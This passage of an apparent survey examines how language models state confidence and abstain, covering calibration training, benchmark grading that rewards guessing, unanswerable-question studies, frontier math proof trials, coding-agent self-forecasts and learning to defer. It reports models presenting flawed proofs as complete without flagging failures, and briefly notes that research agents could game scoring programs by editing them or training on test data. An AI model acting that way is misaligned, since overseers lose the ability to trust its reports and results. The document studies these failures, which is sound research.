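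When stated confidences bunch together, an operator has few usable thresholds for abstention. In Ortiz's original video test, raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.92 cut coverage from 63.0% to 17.3%, because nearly half the answers had a stated confidence between those two values.

Wang and colleagues add a stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the stated confidence in each with a mixed target like DCPO's. Most of these targets would be 0 or 1, because the model solves many questions every time or never, so they select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model then learns to imitate the confidence in all the selected responses, but the reasoning only in the correct ones. Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that already uses the whole range of confidence values. In tests on 16 benchmarks, including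 general reasoning outside the maths used for training, CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking for five reinforcement-learning methods while keeping accuracy about the same.

A more radical fix is to stop using written numbers. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out that a number chosen by random sampling adds its own error. If the correct confidence is 70% and the model writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half, the average squared error rises by 0.01. Training also cannot adjust a sampled number directly, and can only reward or penalise it afterwards. Their method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens, H for high and L for low, and uses their relative probability at the end of the response:

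confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

If H has a probability of 3% and L has 1%, the confidence is 75%. This number can take any value between 0 and 1, is always the same for the same text, and changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can correct it directly. It is still a token probability, but training has tied it to correctness instead of wording. CREDO also gives more weight in training to confident mistakes and unexpected successes. It had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods Fan and colleagues compared on maths and programming.

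People who see only a model's text cannot compute this score unless the company that runs the model supplies it. Like the predictors of Yax and colleagues, CREDO learns from whether answers to its training questions were correct, so on questions unlike those, its confidence may also track consistency more closely than accuracy.

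## Why language models answer when they should abstain

Many people use language models without a program that withholds low-confidence answers, so abstention depends on the model writing "I don't know". Models often answer when they should abstain, sometimes despite internal evidence against answering.

### Reasons to abstain

| Reason | Example | Could a better model answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The question has no answer | A maths problem that omits a necessary condition | No |
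| The model lacks the fact | The birthday of a little-known person | Yes, if someone has recorded the date |
| The task exceeds the model's ability | Counting the letters in a word, for a model that reads text in multi-letter tokens | Yes |

The model itself falls short only when it lacks the fact or the ability to answer. An expert would also decline a question that has no answer, but recognising one takes skill, because a model has to understand a problem fairly well to notice that a condition is missing. The remedy depends on the reason for abstaining. A user can supply a missing condition, a search engine may find a missing fact such as a birthday, and a person or a more capable model can take over a task such as counting.

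A model can lack a fact without any visible distribution shift. A question about a little-known person's birthday looks just like one about Einstein's, so an OOD detector would have no basis for rejecting it. Facts that have changed since training are more like the disagreement between the radiologists at Duke and Emory, because the same question now has a different correct answer.

### How grading rewards guesses

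The OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many facts are still unseen from the share that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match those of the text. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text very badly.

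Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the researchers argue that it often fails to because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while an abstention earns 0. Even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer rated fair despite containing falsehoods.

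OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. The last three columns show the score per 100 questions under different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

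The model that guesses almost every time scores slightly higher than the other model when errors are not penalized, and much lower when they are. Under either penalty, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence level t, tell the model to answer only above it, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then pays if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

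With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. At 60%, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 75%, both choices average 0. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 − t for abstaining, on a different scale.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how such grading would affect a simple safeguard. Each of four models answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The researchers compared ordinary accuracy with the average score when the question included a stated penalty of 1.

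| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalised score without safeguard | Penalised score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, and one who used the penalised score would adopt it. Stating the penalty by itself also raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models can therefore guess less when told the penalty, but they still guess too often. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so at a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

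These results show what grading rewards, but they don't show how much it has shaped the models that companies release. Training experiments provide more direct evidence. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report an earlier study in which they trained three small models with two different rewards. One reward gave credit only for right answers, and the other also penalised errors. On a score that penalises errors, the models trained with the first reward did worse in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question, on a scale where a right answer scores 1 point more than a wrong one.

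Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating the penalty has a drawback, because users rarely mention a confidence threshold in real requests. A model could learn to abstain well on tests where the rules are given and still guess in ordinary conversation.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. Some rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. Some are unclear or lack necessary details, such as a dog's weight when the question asks for its dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram. Others concern events after the model's training. Most of the benchmark therefore tests whether models detect flaws in the question rather than gaps in their own knowledge.

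The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured how often each abstained when it should. They counted a response as abstaining if it expressed doubt, added a caveat or pointed out a flaw in the question. A small language model marked the responses and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample. Scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions with missing patient details. No model was consistently ahead. Larger models were hardly better, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average scores.

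Training models to reason step by step made them less likely to abstain when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in maths and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

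The training reward is a plausible cause. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually uses problems that all have a right answer and rewards only that answer, so the model never gains by abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example responses and human preferences, then declined after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On questions with missing details, however, abstention had already dropped sharply when the models learned from example responses.

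A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many needless abstentions. The models could therefore detect more of the flaws in the questions than their usual answers suggested.

### A warning that does not stop the answer

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for that unused ability inside five open-weight reasoning models. They used competition maths problems altered to be unsolvable, for instance by deleting a condition. The prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the models to write "I don't know" if information was missing. The models still abstained on only 17% to 54% of the altered problems. When they failed to abstain, they sometimes invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, and sometimes kept trying new approaches until they reached the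 10,000-token limit.

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' internal states to test whether the models had detected the flaw, using 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and by the end most of them classified over 80% of problems correctly. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and told the models to answer immediately. In more than half of the cases where a model had otherwise run out of tokens, it could abstain correctly when interrupted. The models could often explain the flaw too, but in asking for an explanation, the researchers had already told them that the question was unanswerable.

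Language models that answer unanswerable questions seem to have an internal signal that they should abstain, but it is too weak to change the answer. A probe can extract information that the model barely uses. When Liu and colleagues interrupted a model that later failed to abstain, it wrote "I don't know" less often, and with lower probability, than a model that later succeeded. The title *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* therefore makes the failure sound more deliberate than the evidence warrants.

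Monitoring the internal signs of unanswerability during reasoning, and intervening to encourage abstention when they appeared, raised abstention on the altered problems considerably, to between 61% and 78%. Accuracy on solvable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 percentage points. The method also worked on a separate collection of simpler word problems, where abstention rose from 31–82% to 55–93%. For this kind of question, a large part of the failure lies in the action premise, and a system outside the model can correct some of it.

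### When a familiar name switches off refusal

A missing fact can cause a different failure, in which the warning measures the wrong thing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older small model, handles questions about people. They examined features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. On their account, the process works as follows:

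1. A user's question activates "can't answer" features by default.
2. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
3. The model answers if the suppression is strong enough, and otherwise declines.

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "basketball". It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name they had invented. When they activated the "known answer" features, it answered that Batkin played chess.

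The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Recognising his name apparently suppressed the refusal, although the model could not recall his work. The signal premise fails here, much as it does in an OOD detector that measures how unusual an input looks instead of whether the answer will be wrong. The evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, and the tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the network. The researchers say the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

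### Guessing among the strongest models

Current models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026 by a firm that tests AI models, contains difficult factual questions in business, law, health, software and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

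Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4% at high effort, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%, also at high effort.

The rate has to be read alongside accuracy. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to reconstruct roughly how two of the leading models behaved:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort |
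|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, but when it did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It would lead Gemini 4 Carbon by nine points under right-or-wrong grading, but it trails by eight on the net score. With a penalty of 3 per error, it would score close to zero and Carbon about 45. The models might have answered differently if the questions had stated that penalty. Still, such a large difference between two models that both know a great deal suggests that frequent guessing is not inevitable in language models.

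A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, so a low rate does not prove good judgement. On the version before v1.1, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Recognising limits can be easier for a model with less knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while one with some ability has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

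Developers have made progress on both measures. When the benchmark appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, and was slightly more accurate. The new model was thus much less inclined to guess.

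### Training models to abstain

Training can reduce guessing, but the model usually gives fewer right answers as well. In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, when to answer trivia questions. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, which gives the same incentive as the penalty above. They ran each of four versions of the training three times.

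They also tested two methods that leave the answering model unchanged and withhold some of its answers. One filters answers by P(True), the probability that the model assigns to its own answer being true. The other uses a selector, a copy of the model trained to recognise the model's correct answers. The table shows results per 100 questions from TriviaQA, the training dataset, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

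| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning (range of four versions) | 20–32 | 6–14 | 54–73 |
| Filter | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Selector | 26 | 4 | 69 |

Reinforcement learning removed 20 to 28 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost 13 to 26 right ones to needless refusals. The trade-off was better with the selector, which removed 30 wrong answers and lost about 19 right ones. By the researchers' own score, three of the four reinforcement-learning versions did slightly worse than declining every question, because their answers were not right often enough for the thresholds. Differences between the versions were inconsistent across training runs.

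One obstacle is that a model cannot learn the value of abstaining if it never abstains. The training compares each response with others to the same question. If the model answers every time, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally, so the comparison doesn't change and the model learns nothing from the threshold. Confidence training has a similar problem with confidence values that a model rarely states.

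The training also transferred poorly. Terven and colleagues tested every method, without adjustment, on NQ-Open, a set of web search questions. Per 100 questions, the original model gave 15 right answers and 42 wrong ones, while the selector gave 5 right and 4 wrong. The selector's error rate was 43%, although the thresholds allowed at most 35% and 15%. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.65 for P(True), but its probabilities were too high for the new questions. Every method scored below zero, which is the score for declining every question. Automatic marking had counted some right answers as wrong because it did not recognise their form. After a partial human review corrected these, the selector's score was too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than never answering.

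## Self-assessment on research problems and long tasks

A developer can train a selector on a model's past successes and mistakes on trivia questions because the correct answers are on record. Unsolved problems have no recorded answers. A model that attempts one has to judge its own work with no close precedent in its training data, and experts may need days to check its judgment.

### Ten unpublished problems

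In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten problems on 5 February 2026 and the solutions eight days later.

Google DeepMind entered two versions of Aletheia, a mathematics agent that uses the company's Gemini models, each with a different base model. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*) pasted in the problems unchanged and did not intervene while the agent worked. Both versions offered proofs for the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. At least two mathematicians then assessed each problem's proofs.

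| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | Right |
| 5 | Right | Wrong (misread the question) |
| 7 | Wrong (critical flaw) | Right |
| 8 | Wrong (inadequate) | Right, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Right | Right |
| 10 | Right | Right |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | No answer | No answer |

Each version therefore had a coverage of 60%. Version A got two of its six answers wrong, for a selective risk of 33%. Version B got one wrong, or two if the disputed proof counts as a failure. Six answers are too few to establish an error rate, because two errors in six are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 78%.

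The headline result was higher, with all six problems solved, but Feng and colleagues reached it by choosing the better of two proofs for each problem. They acknowledge that this choice drew on their own expertise, so the result reflects the work of mathematicians as well as Aletheia. Choosing between the two proofs at random would have given 4.5 correct answers on average.

Even the experts' verdicts left some doubt. None of the seven who read version B's proof of problem 8 found an error, but they disagreed about whether its sketchy steps were too vague for a proof that should need only minor revisions.

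Other systems answered every problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten, produced with some human guidance and selection. OpenAI believed at least five were probably right, and had changed its mind about a sixth that it first thought correct. First Proof's own team had tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think before the release. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, these models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

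If each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, Aletheia's two versions score 2 and 4, while a system that answers all ten problems and gets two right scores −6. But AI at the time could apparently solve at least some of the problems Aletheia declined, since OpenAI's five likely successes include two of them, problems 4 and 6. Feng and colleagues accept this tradeoff because expert time for checking proofs is scarce, and they suspect that many mathematicians would prefer a system that solves fewer problems but is right more often.

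### Where Aletheia's silence came from

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia's method as a loop of generating, verifying and correcting. For First Proof it worked roughly as follows:

1. A generator writes a candidate proof.
2. A verifier, which is also a language model, looks for errors.
3. The generator revises the proof or tries again until one passes.
4. If none passes, the agent reports that it found no solution or runs out of time.
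5. A separate model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, checks any proof that emerges. Its prompt tells it to analyse the problem independently, go through the proof line by line and label it correct, wrong or fixable.

Harder problems tend to take longer, so running out of time can serve as a crude warning, even though it is not a judgement that a proof is wrong. But version B solved problem 7, which took about ten times as much computation as any problem Aletheia had attempted before.

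Thirteen proofs reached the final check. The model labelled version B's proof of problem 3 wrong and withheld it. It labelled ten others correct, including two that the experts rejected. It tried to repair the remaining two, but version A's proof of problem 7 was still critically flawed. In total, the final check stopped one proof and passed three bad ones. The verifier inside the loop may have filtered out more.

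Each new attempt in that loop is another chance for the verifier to accept a flawed proof. If a verifier passes 10% of flawed proofs, independently each time, and the generator submits ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Problem 7 needed unusually many rounds before the verifier accepted a proof.

Version A's proof had a subtle flaw. It used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without establishing the finiteness conditions under which the rule holds. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used this proof to test a verifier that runs on GPT-5.4. The paper reports that the model had difficulty refuting the step precisely, because counterexamples were scarce on the web and absent from the model's own knowledge. The researchers also expected the verifier to pursue a false lead about another assumption,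 so before the test they shortened the proof and stated that assumption explicitly.

A second model is thus a limited safeguard on new problems, because detecting a missing condition takes much the same knowledge that the generator lacked.

### Proofs on demand

In First Proof's second, more formal test, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. They recruited 30 experts to referee the results without knowing which system had produced them. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and Moonshot, from UCLA, mostly or entirely used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

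The table counts the editors' verdicts. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The last column shows how many of the failed proofs were, according to the summaries of the referees' reports, openly presented as incomplete.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
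| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 of 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 of 9 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because server errors prevented it from answering problem 6. Overall, 17 proofs passed and 22 failed, and in only five of the failures did the system admit that its proof was incomplete. ProofCouncil said it had not proved the main result of problem 4, and Moonshot acknowledged a gap in problem 5. Momus described its work on problems 2, 5 and 9 as partial, although most of its text on problem 9 read like a complete solution. A referee also saw signs that Momus had realised its work on problem 4 had gone wrong. Some of Momus's caveats may have come from its controlling program, which inserted disclaimers when technical faults corrupted a run.

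The summaries record no admission in any proof that passed, so discarding the five would have lost no right answers, but it would have lowered the error rate only from 56% to 50%.

The test did not encourage abstention. Its rules called for ten written solutions from each system, and OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". ChatGPT returned ten proofs and did not flag any of the five that failed. Nobody ran ChatGPT without that instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt can make models abstain more often, which suggests that a prompt could also make them abstain less often.

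ChatGPT's failures were often hard to spot. For problem 4, it cited a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, but that paper, though real, contains no such theorem. For problem 5, it correctly identified the "key point" but supported it with a misstated result, an error that Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would struggle to find. For problem 8, it explained the easy material at length but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph.

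Referees repeatedly saw proofs that were meticulous in the routine parts but gave little or no argument at the hardest step. This is a problem for any confidence score that averages over a long text. If 99 steps each have a 99.9% chance of being right and one has a 20% chance, the average is 99.1%, but the chance that the whole proof is right is about 18%.

Wrong citations revealed more of the failed proofs than the systems' admissions did. Referees flagged a false, irrelevant or invented citation in 10 of the 22 failed proofs and in 3 of the 17 that passed. Anyone with the cited paper can check a citation, though it may take an expert to see that a real theorem does not support the claim. The harnesses tried to check their citations but still missed many errors.

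All the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. Problem 2 was a variant of a theorem Richard Schwartz had recently proved, and three systems solved it by adapting his argument, in places line by line. No system made substantial progress on problem 4. But unfamiliarity was an unreliable sign of failure. Problem 7 concerned a newly defined object, and all four systems solved it by finding a counterexample. A detector that abstained because the definition was unfamiliar would have withheld four correct answers. ProofCouncil's flawless solution to problem 5 used a different approach from the human one.

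Extra computation improved the answers more than it improved the reporting of failures. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT alone, and solved two problems on which ChatGPT failed, but it gave no warning about two of its own three failures.

### Coding agents that forecast their own success

Researchers can study many more cases in software, because hidden tests can show whether a program works. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding repairs to real software. A typical repair changes about 107 lines across four files. Three models from late 2025 attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance of success at several stages.

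Before the work, the assessor could read the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it could also read the proposed changes (the patch). In a third arrangement, it was prompted to look for bugs in the patch before giving its forecast. It could never run the tests. The table gives the mean forecast and the AUROC, which here is the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher forecast than a failed one.

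| Assessment | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| Ordinary review afterwards | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Bug hunt afterwards | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

All the forecasts were far too high, which fits the hard-easy effect because these tasks are difficult. The forecasts also ranked patches poorly. After an ordinary review, Gemini predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time, and its forecasts separated good patches from bad ones hardly better than chance. Stronger models will succeed more often, which will narrow the gap between forecast and outcome even if their judgement stays the same, but it won't improve the ranking.

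Forecasts made before the work ranked outcomes slightly better than ordinary reviews for all three models, although the assessor had less information. The sample is small, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the early assessor gave a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer, who had seen a tidy patch, gave 82%, but the patch failed.

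Bug-hunting prompts gave the best calibration. The ordinary assessor gave a one-line change to a library catalogue an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting assessor found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. An operator who accepted every patch with a forecast of at least 70% would let through 72% of the failed patches with ordinary review and 45% with bug hunting.

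The better calibration may come from two different effects. For GPT, the bug hunt lowered forecasts by nearly the same amount for successful patches (11 points) and failed ones (12 points), so it added pessimism without improving how the forecasts ranked the patches. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary forecasts, which cannot improve the ranking either, did better, with a calibration error of 1% instead of 30%. For Gemini, forecasts fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and for Claude by 16 and 8, which suggests that the assessors had found some real faults. With only 22 to 27 successes per model, chance could explain these differences.

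An agent that monitors its own progress might stop a failing attempt before wasting more effort. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to forecast their chance of success after a quarter, a half and three quarters of their steps. Claude's mean forecast dropped from 58% to 37% and then 17%, but it dropped slightly more on successes than on failures. A rule that halted work when confidence fell would have abandoned good attempts along with bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since the AUROC of its forecasts rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as it worked.

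Agreement between models from different companies was not a reliable sign that a prediction was right. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Under the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Most of the tasks would also remain undone even with better forecasts. Under the coverage ceiling given earlier, a system with GPT's 35% success rate could submit at most 37% of its patches at a 5% error rate, even if it knew exactly which ones worked.

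### Agents that run experiments

An agent doing research has to choose what to try and judge the result. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) removed the new method from each of five prominent 2025 machine-learning papers, leaving the data, the older methods and the scoring program. Agents had to invent a method that beat the older ones.

An agent using GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs and completed an average of 26.5% of each problem's subtasks. The successful run surpassed the original paper's solution, so the agent was capable of excellent work but very unreliable. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, showed a similar gap between capability and reliability. Garikaparthi and colleagues list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the GPT-5 agent's recurring faults. The agent could run the scoring program at any time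 to find out whether an idea had failed, but it had to choose which ideas to spend its limited time and money on before it had those scores.

A scoring program is also trustworthy only if the agent cannot manipulate it. An agent might edit the program, train on the test data or write the desired result directly into its output. ResearchGym therefore uses a second agent to inspect the logs and file changes after each run.

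### Checks that do not depend on familiarity

In a formal proof system such as Lean, mathematicians or models write a statement and its proof in a precise language, and a program checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules. The program has no training data, so no proof can be out of distribution for it, and it applies the same rules in new fields as in old ones.

A fallible verifier becomes less useful on hard problems even if its own skill stays the same. Suppose a model proves 60% of familiar problems and 10% of new ones, and writes a flawed proof for the rest. A fallible verifier passes every correct proof and 10% of the flawed ones, while a formal checker passes only correct proofs. If every correct proof has a formal version, the results are:

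| Problems | Answered with fallible verifier | Wrong among those | Answered with formal checker | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 64% | 6% | 60% | 0% |
| New | 19% | 47% | 10% | 0% |

The fallible verifier's error rate rises from 6% to 47% because a larger share of the proofs it checks are flawed. In practice, it would probably also become worse at judging proofs. With the formal checker, the signal and threshold premises hold under any shift, and new problems reduce only coverage, not the reliability of the answers.

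Repeated attempts are harmless for the same reason. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a team of language-model agents that proved 4,257 lemmas about software in about 16 days without human help. One agent drafted a proof and submitted it to Coq, a system similar to Lean. If Coq rejected the proof, another agent used the error message to revise it, and they repeated this until Coq accepted the proof or they reached a limit. A flawed proof could not pass by luck, however many drafts the agents submitted.

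The checker cannot verify that the formal statement expresses the intended question. Aletheia's version B misread problem 5. If it had translated its own reading into Lean, a valid proof would have passed and still answered the wrong question. A person therefore has to read the statement, but this can take much less work than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's recent papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the statement uses the standard library's definition of the function.

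A formal proof can also be correct without helping anyone understand it. AI solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with a formal proof, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. Its author wrote much of the text with ChatGPT and then checked it by hand.

### How OpenAI's results were filtered

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. These were roughly 9% of the about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

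The other results depended on checks that can miss errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error. Another fourteen proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

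The release looks like selective prediction at 9% coverage, with a low error rate among the answers. It would show that the model can identify its own failures only if the other 3,600 or so problems were discarded because the model reported failing on them. Another program may instead have rejected its proofs, or people may have removed them.

OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, does not explain how the results were selected. It gives the average computation per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and OpenAI promises summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent, but this does not explain the selection either. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that outsiders could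 not tell whether Lean was used to check finished proofs or as part of a repeated process of correction. The low error rate is therefore evidence for the whole process, and the model's judgement of its own work may have contributed little to it.

### Work without an exact check

A program can check some mathematical answers directly, without a formal proof, as when a problem asks for an object with certain properties. But Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a collection of unsolved problems, notes that most new results are prose proofs that are difficult to verify. Translating them into Lean is possible in principle, but the standard library still lacks definitions that some fields need.

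Software tests are less complete than proofs because they can miss failures in conditions developers did not foresee. A score in a machine-learning experiment shows how a method did on particular data, not whether the explanation in the write-up is right.

For other work, such as reading a mammogram before a biopsy, no check is available when the decision has to be made. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proving theorems. Where no program can judge the work, people have to, which is slow and expensive. Refereeing the 39 proofs in First Proof's second batch took 30 specialists and included a two-day meeting at Harvard, even though the problems had known solutions.

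## What happens after the system abstains

When no program can check the work, a system that abstains usually passes the case to a person. This handover, called deferral, helps only if the person decides better than the system would have, and soon enough to matter.

### Choosing who decides

The abstention rules described so far depend only on how likely the system is to be right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) explains why that can be a mistake, using the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Under those rules, the model would normally pass such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Where the doctor is strong, the model should hand over cases more readily than its uncertainty alone would justify.

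Ordinary training for abstention adds a fixed penalty for every case the model declines. *Learning to defer* instead uses the loss from the decision of the person who takes over the case, so the model learns from records of what that person got right and wrong. The two methods are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for when all mistakes are equally bad. If m is the person's answer and y the correct one, the system should defer when

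maxₖ P(y = k | x) ≤ P(m = y | x)

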